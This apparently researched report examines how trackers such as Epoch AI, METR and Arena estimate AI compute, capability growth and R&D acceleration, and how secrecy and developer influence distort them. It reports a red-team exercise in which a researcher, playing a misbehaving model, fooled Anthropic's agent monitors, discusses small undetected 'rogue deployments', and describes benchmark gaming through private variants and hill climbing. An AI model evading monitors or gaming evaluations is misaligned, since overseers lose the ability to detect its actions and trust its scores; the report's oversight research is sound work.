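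Kaplan attributes Anthropic's low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). McCandlish believes that Anthropic also trains more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledges that the company cannot see their data. If competitors' totals are also lower than outsiders think, estimates for the whole industry are too high, mainly because they rely on outdated comparisons. If only Anthropic's are lower, outsiders mostly need to correct their figures for one company. The disclosure is consistent with both explanations, and other developers would have to publish their totals to show which is right.

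Whether estimates are too high or too low affects how people interpret AI progress. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, distinguishes between progress from more compute and progress from "know-how". Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, so growth that depends on compute could run into physical limits. Know-how does not face the same limits and could improve much faster.

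Overestimating compute growth makes better methods look less important than they are. For example, a developer's models might improve in a year as much as a 15-fold increase in compute would have improved them. An outsider who thinks the developer's compute grew fivefold will attribute a factor of three to better methods. If compute really grew only 2.5-fold, better methods contributed a factor of six.

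### Two forecasts from the spring of 2025

When METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The table projects the seven-month doubling time forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and compares the results with later measurements. It also shows a projection with a four-month doubling time, close to what METR later found for models since 2023.

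| Model | Seven-month rate | Four-month rate | METR's estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The seven-month rate was too slow for all three models, with each forecast falling below the model's entire interval. The miss is slightly less clear because the starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 1.8 hours, the top of its interval, the forecast for Opus 4.6 rises to 5.9 hours, just inside that model's interval. METR also enlarged its set of tasks between measurements, and its first measurement of GPT-5, about 2.3 hours, was much closer to the forecast.

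Neither point makes much difference by November 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would have reached about eight hours by then, but METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* objected that its argument relied too heavily on a seven-month doubling time. The commenter pointed to OpenAI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which surprised many people and fitted a doubling time of 3.45 months, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

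A forecast can also become impossible to score because the test is unreliable beyond a certain level. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos would have a horizon of 16 hours, based on the relationship between overall benchmark scores and METR's horizons in 14 earlier models. Donahue published the forecast before METR had tested Mythos, which is good practice because nobody can then adjust it to fit the result. A month later, though, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tasks could have shown that the prediction was much too high but not that it was too low.

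The other forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), had a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario gave about ten and its aggressive one about 80.

The researchers first projected each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, which together implied growth of 4.6 times a year. They then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest in much the same pattern as between 2010 and 2024, and that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year. They counted each base model once, however many versions its developer made from it.

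The deadline is weeks away, but nobody can do the count properly. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the central projection was too high, since a leading developer released several important models in 2026 and most were below the threshold. But the compute totals for other companies' models are mostly unknown. Even with good estimates, models near the threshold would be hard to classify, because a model with a "Confident" estimate anywhere between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP could be on either side.

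The forecast covered only models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate, and its assumption that leaving out the others would make little difference has clearly not held up. In 2023, the researchers had figures for 44 of 70 notable base models (63%), which they extrapolated to 61 of 88 in 2025 and 140 of 155 (90%) in 2030. Instead, estimates have become scarcest for the leading models, which are the most likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A low count of models above that threshold in 2027 could therefore reflect secrecy as much as smaller training runs.

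### How errors come to light

Outsiders can find mistakes more easily if a tracker publishes its working as well as its result. Nesov listed the assumptions behind the 3 × 10^26 estimate, so readers could see which ones changed. Epoch AI's model database includes notes on how it reached individual estimates, and Epoch gives an email address for corrections. METR's open data let ErnestScribbler and Fithian do independent analyses, which found problems with the human task times. METR's own graph does not show these problems.

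An estimate is easier to judge fairly when it includes an interval. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 extends to both sides of 10^26 FLOP, which shows that the evidence did not settle whether the model was above or below that figure. Giving only the middle of the range, 10^26, would have hidden that uncertainty. Intervals can also be wrong. About nine in ten of Epoch AI's 90% intervals should contain the true value if they are sound, but checking this would require developers to disclose dozens of compute totals they had kept secret.

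Definitions also change, and a dated record helps readers tell a new definition from new evidence. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists revisions to the documentation of its model database. One revision redefined the database's confidence labels as 90% intervals. Epoch AI's page of common questions still describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of three, although under the new definition about one in ten could be further off. In May 2025 Epoch AI changed its formula for the electrical power used in training to allow for models that predate modern data centres. METR numbers the versions of its test suite, so readers can tell that GPT-5's horizon rose because the tasks changed, not the model.

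A correct figure can also mislead once it is out of date. Epoch AI's summary of its databases and findings lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus as the largest known AI data centre, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The summary links to a poll from July 2026, so it was last edited that month or later. On 5 November, Epoch AI's dashboard listed Colossus 2 as the largest, with 1.5 million, so anyone still relying on the summary would have underestimated the largest known site by about half.

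Both figures may have been correct when Epoch AI first published them. New Carlisle had about 686,000 H100-equivalents in March. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a doubling time of seven months, and at that rate the record would reach 1.5 million about eight months later, in November. The dashboard shows when Epoch AI last updated it, so readers can judge how far the figure may have moved since. At the same doubling rate, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, when Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million.

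## What stays hidden, and what access have trackers obtained?

Trackers can correct their mistakes and widen their uncertainty intervals, but they cannot estimate well what they never see. Much of what determines an AI company's progress happens on its own computers and leaves no public trace. Trackers have learned some of it by persuading companies to give them access. New laws also require developers to report a little more, mostly to officials.

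### What public evidence cannot show

Developers use unreleased models internally, and including these models can change estimates of how fast a company is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump from the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models' scores are not. Including the latest of the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

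Outsiders also can't see algorithmic advances, which are training methods that get more capability from the same compute. A company can halve the compute it needs without building anything that would appear in satellite images. Outsiders notice only later, when a model performs better than its estimated compute would suggest. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published show that their pretraining improved, but not what they changed.

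An outsider also cannot tell from a building what its chips are doing. Suppose two companies each have a million H100-equivalents, and one uses 66% of them to develop better models while the other uses 20%. Both would look the same in satellite images and sales data. Company accounts sometimes separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, but only in money and only for past periods.

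Trackers find it hardest to see how much AI speeds up a company's own research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that others at METR dispute, tried to estimate this from a figure Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and only someone who can read Anthropic's code could check whether it does.

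Staff surveys don't settle the question either. Anthropic published a survey suggesting that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers could not interpret the result without knowing what employees were asked or how long they spent answering. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, quoted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.6 to 2.1 times on average. Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast research is moving, because a person who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to finish an experiment.

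### How much developers disclose by choice

Companies volunteer little of this information. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58, then recently fell to 40, according to Stanford HAI (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies disclose least about training compute, training data, how people use their models and what effects the models have.

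Part of the latest fall in the average score comes from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM tightened several indicators in 2025 so that companies would earn points only for useful information, and a developer could therefore have repeated its 2024 disclosures and scored lower. The four newly added companies all finished in the bottom half, which also lowered the average. Their addition does not explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, the two drops that Stanford HAI highlights. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, which suggests that at least part of its decline came from disclosing less.

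A company with a high score can still have disclosed wrong figures, because the index only measures whether the company disclosed them.

### Four levels of access

Trackers have several ways to get information that companies don't disclose voluntarily, but the methods that reveal the most tend to leave trackers with the least control over what they publish.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who controls publication |
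|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces, such as permits, satellite images and filings | Sites, chips sold, spending | What the chips are doing; unreleased models | The tracker |
| Ordinary paid use of a model | Abilities, speed and price of released products | Training methods; internal models | The tracker, within the terms of service |
| Negotiated inside access | Internal models, training data and compute, staff's views, incidents | Whatever the company does not show | The tracker, after the company's redactions |
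| Disclosure required by law | Whatever the law names | Whatever the law leaves out | The law and the authority that receives the report |

A tracker can test a model without asking the developer's permission by paying for it like any other customer. METR occasionally does this after a release, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But the finished product may include filters that block some requests, and the developer can change it at any time. The developer may also hide the model's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. METR had access to that text for its Frontier Risk Report.

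### Inside four companies

METR did the work for that report with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public evidence METR could include in the public version.

METR reported as one of its main findings that no company's most capable model could reason through a long series of steps without writing them out, and information from the companies about how their models were built supported this. The limit makes a system that reads the text more likely to detect when an agent is planning something harmful. Outsiders could look for the same limit by testing a model's answers, but they could not have examined its design. METR also had to rely on the companies' word for some things, such as that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

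One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR's publications page, *Updates*, listed a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research.

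From this, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. An outsider with only public evidence could have shown that the models were good at programming, but could hardly have judged whether a rogue deployment would be caught.

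### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR deeper access later in the year. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

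METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

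This estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable choices gave METR values from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. If the second explanation is right, 1.9 better reflects Anthropic's real progress.

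METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Hiring more researchers or giving them more chips can also speed up progress, so a credible estimate of AI's share requires staff and compute records that Anthropic doesn't publish. METR stressed that its 80% figure was very uncertain even with those records.

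The findings surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies.

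Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible, but METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

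That difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### What readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and used it heavily. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to keep out confidential details that might help competitors speed up.

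METR had secured the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning. For example, METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

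Two weeks earlier, METR had published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on terms that looked much worse, since Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration assessment used the company's training records. How much a company removes seems to depend at least as much on how sensitive the evidence is as on the formal terms, so deeper access may well bring more redactions.

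Trackers can also show how a company's comments affected their work. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one. It advised people to read the original, which covered the report as METR first received it.

### What the law makes developers report

Three laws require developers of large models to submit reports. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

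| Law | What developers report to officials | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP; serious incidents; technical documentation on request | A summary of the content used for training |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of the risks from using models internally | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model |
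| RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework |

The European documentation must state the compute used in training, often as a number of operations, and how long training took. The EU's AI Office can therefore obtain a total for models whose compute Epoch AI can only guess or has given up estimating. But the office must protect trade secrets, and although the Act provides for a public list of models that pose systemic risks, it does not require anyone to publish their compute.

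In California, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. The office will publish only an anonymised annual summary, beginning in 2027. Large developers must, however, use the public report on a new model to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets.

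These public reports also cover only models above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less, so the reporting duty may not apply to them, although the company publishes long system cards anyway. None of the three laws requires developers to tell the public how they divide their compute between research and customers, or how much AI speeds up their research.

### Auditors under the White House accord

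Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 voluntarily pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit. It says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It presents the arrangement as a substitute for publishing sensitive information, in which evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

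Cotra (2026) sets out the main objection to auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science is not yet ready for it. An auditor needs a clear claim and a settled way to test it, but companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no agreed method of measuring that risk. An auditor's approval would therefore rest on private judgement, and other researchers could not learn from the evidence or improve the method. Counting chip-hours is much closer to ordinary accounting, so the objection applies less to it than to judgements about whether a model is safe.

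### Proposals for more disclosure

METR has been asking for more since at least March 2025, when it advised the White House's science office on a national AI plan. It wanted the government to prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain scale, and to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research.

Three months later METR published a paper on what companies should share about risk. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers should disclose more about their training processes and about what their internal models can do, including models they never release. If publishing the information would do harm, they could share it only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that such rules might discourage companies from looking for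 risks, since a company that finds none has none to report.

By late 2026 METR had drawn on its experience of assessments inside AI companies to propose that developers work with it on three questions. The first was what could be learned from a company's internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. The second was whether AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and the third was how much automation was speeding up the company's progress.

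The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a more detailed plan for disclosing how companies divide their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company log every job that runs on its chips and convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It would then separate the jobs that help to improve capabilities from those that don't, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. An invented example of such a disclosure looks like this:

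| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety work | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The plan is meant to let a company prove that it has slowed down. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to improve capabilities more slowly, but a company that moved chips from research to serving customers would currently have no way to prove it. In the post announcing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) argue that almost any agreement to slow down would benefit from such disclosures, because otherwise a company could follow the rules on some of its compute and hide the rest. They also say that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

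A company's easiest way to cheat might be to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each disclosure describe about 30 projects from the supposedly harmless category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. The chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is:

chance = 1 − (1 − mislabelled share)^30

The chance would be 96% if 10% of the compute in that category were mislabelled. If only 2% were, it would be 45% for one disclosure, though repeated samples would soon raise it. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description, which could be difficult because much safety research also makes models more capable.

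A company could also run research on computers outside the logging system. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme could not verify a slowdown against a company determined to cheat, but stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company follows its framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

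### Secrecy, security and staff

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, but there is also a safety argument for secrecy. If Anthropic published the training records behind METR's estimate, competitors could copy what worked, and the industry might move faster. This argument is strongest for algorithms and weakest for totals. A breakdown of compute into six categories would not show a competitor how to train a better model, although a sudden change in the shares might reveal that a company had begun a large training run.

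Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. More readers might find an explanation that both teams missed. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could subpoena Anthropic and see the unredacted report, which would add some scrutiny without giving the information to competitors.

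Each outsider given access is another target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). It already had six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model have access to information about it, and they refer to it only by a codename (METR, 2026). These rules reduce the harm that one careless or dishonest employee could do, but they also limit how many colleagues can check the work.

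Recruiting enough qualified people may be harder than ensuring they keep information confidential. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from within METR describing the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Its staff were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted.

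The Anthropic assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, which is just over half a person's working year. Following the five largest frontier developers continuously at that intensity would take only 12 or 13 people, but they would be answering one question about each company, and they would need to understand frontier training well enough to notice when an internal figure was misleading. Most people with that knowledge work for the developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so experienced staff may now be scarcer than money.

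## Can the companies being measured bend the measurement?

Trackers need money, staff and often the cooperation of the companies they measure, and whoever provides these may gain influence over them. A tracker is captured when its choices or findings shift towards the interests of those it monitors or those who fund it. This can happen even if everything it publishes is true, because it might study an easier question, leave out an awkward comparison or accept test conditions that suit one company.

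A company can influence a tracker by paying it or by owning the tracker's test. It can give researchers access to its models and later take it away, or offer them jobs. It can also tune its models to the test, which distorts the result even if the tracker is completely independent. The best-documented cases are FrontierMath (Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark) and Arena (a ranking based on users' votes). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting AI progress, discusses both as failures of independence.

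### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. Ars Technica reported that the questions remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. But OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but didn't get it until OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model.

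On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%. The same day, Epoch AI issued a new version of its paper that added thanks to OpenAI for its support, according to *bruce's Shortform*. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a forum post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

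Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied to that post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark and how much of the data OpenAI could see.

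Epoch AI's later accounts don't quite match this. It wrote in a clarification that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch AI had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. The contract may have barred Epoch AI only from naming OpenAI, but that doesn't explain how it could tell some contributors about OpenAI.

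It is less clear whether OpenAI's access affected o3's score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and said afterwards that it had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI could not check the score independently at the time because it had not yet finished a holdout set, problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Access to a benchmark can help a developer even if it never trains on the problems. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company able to run a test whenever it likes can use it for hill climbing, which means trying many changes to a model and keeping those that raise the score. For example, a team with ten candidate training methods could run all ten resulting models on FrontierMath and release the one that scored highest. The released model's score would then be somewhat inflated.

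Epoch AI's answer was a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A set this small can reveal only a large advantage. If a model really solves 25% of such problems, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6 percentage points

On the other 250 problems, the standard error is about 3 points. If the two groups are equally hard, the gap between a model's scores on them has to reach about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The holdout set could therefore reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but not a five-point gain from hill climbing.

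Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both when it releases a benchmark. Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI models' FrontierMath results. The existing arrangement stayed in place under the new rules. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

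### The 2026 audit

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI, so OpenAI, which owns the benchmark, appears to have helped pay for the checking.

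Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. Scores rose because the old answer key had marked some correct answers wrong. A model that had memorised that key would have lost points on the corrected problems, so the general rise is mild evidence against memorisation, but it isn't evidence for or against hill climbing.

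The errors also show a drawback of secrecy. Mathematicians anywhere can check a published problem, but for about 18 months very few people could check most of FrontierMath. Anyone who used the scores in that time, including in indexes that combine several benchmarks, was relying on a partly faulty test. OpenAI could look for the mistakes itself, but its competitors could not because they had no access to the problems.

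### Arena and private testing

Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses a statistical model to turn users' votes into a score for each AI model. Leaving out ties, the difference between two scores predicts how often users will prefer one model to the other:

chance that users prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

With a lead of 100 points, the higher-scoring model should win 64% of the time, and with a lead of 11 points, 51.6%. Small differences can still matter commercially, because many of the top models have similar scores.

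In April 2025 Meta submitted to Arena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to please human judges and that differed from the model it released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the judges' comparisons, added the public version to its leaderboard and promised to change its policies.

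Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this was part of a wider practice. They combined data from two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025, they also collected comparisons from the site and asked anonymous models to identify themselves. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so the counts are approximate.

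The team found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Counting variants tested for Arena's separate ranking of models that handle images would raise Meta's total to 43. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories. A developer could see how its variants scored, release the best variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

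Choosing the best score from several variants exaggerates a model's quality even if the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. The expected gain depends on how many variants the developer tests and how widely their scores vary. The table gives the average gain for normally distributed scores, with a standard deviation of 5 or 25 points.

| Variants tested | Gain if scores vary by 5 points | Gain if scores vary by 25 points |
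|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 38 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 50 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 56 points |

The size of the gain is the main point of dispute. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the variation arbitrarily and that their result follows from that choice. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says even this would disappear as new votes came in.

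LMArena's figure seems to include only luck, since it corresponds to a variation of about 5 points, close to the random error expected in a score based on 3,000 votes. Real variants also differ in style and ability, and a developer that tests many of them can find the one voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The objection is that the variant voters prefer may not be better at other things, and that new votes can't correct for this because they come from people with much the same tastes. Meta, for example, tuned a version of Maverick for those tastes.

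Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on LMArena itself. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a developer allowed to choose between two noisy scores can publish the higher one.

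### Unequal data from the same users

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can collect the questions users put to an anonymous model and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the platform and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a small start-up. Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models had only 47 names.

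To estimate how much this data helps, the team trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the data's share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI rather than by human voters. Rankings on ArenaHard and Arena agree closely, but a gain from training on similar questions may not fully carry over. The experiment therefore shows that a developer could tune a model to Arena's users, but not how many points the model would gain on Arena.

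Another part of the dispute came mostly from different definitions of "open". LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. The published paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, or 38.6% in total.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Under its policy, public since March 2024, any developer could submit private models if the platform had room. Singh and colleagues believed that only some developers knew this. Both claims may be true, since a policy can be open to everyone and still mostly benefit the companies that know how to use it. The researchers had an interest of their own, as several worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that Cohere had submitted private variants for the study.

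Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a company that can test dozens of models and hide the poor results has a strong incentive to game the ranking. The hidden scores would also have shown the public how consistently a company builds good models.

### What Arena changed

Arena has fixed some of these problems. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which contains Arena's current rules, directly addresses what Meta did. It requires a developer that wants a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the test version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

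Arena also marks the score of any model it has tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. It originally promised to do this only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score.

But developers can still test several private variants and receive the results confidentially. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, but the current policy contains neither rule. Arena also seems to have weakened its commitment to sharing data. In 2025 it promised to publish all the votes behind its leaderboard from July that year. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only "a fraction" of the data collected. That could still include all the votes, since Arena also collects questions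 and answers, but the policy no longer guarantees it.

### Who pays the trackers

Arena, Epoch AI and METR get their money in very different ways.

| Tracker | Main known funding | Payments from AI developers | Other links to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | $450 million from investors since May 2025 | Sells evaluations to OpenAI, Google, xAI and others | Shares data with developers |
| Epoch AI | $50.1 million in listed donations since 2022 | Paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Owns AI and chip stocks |
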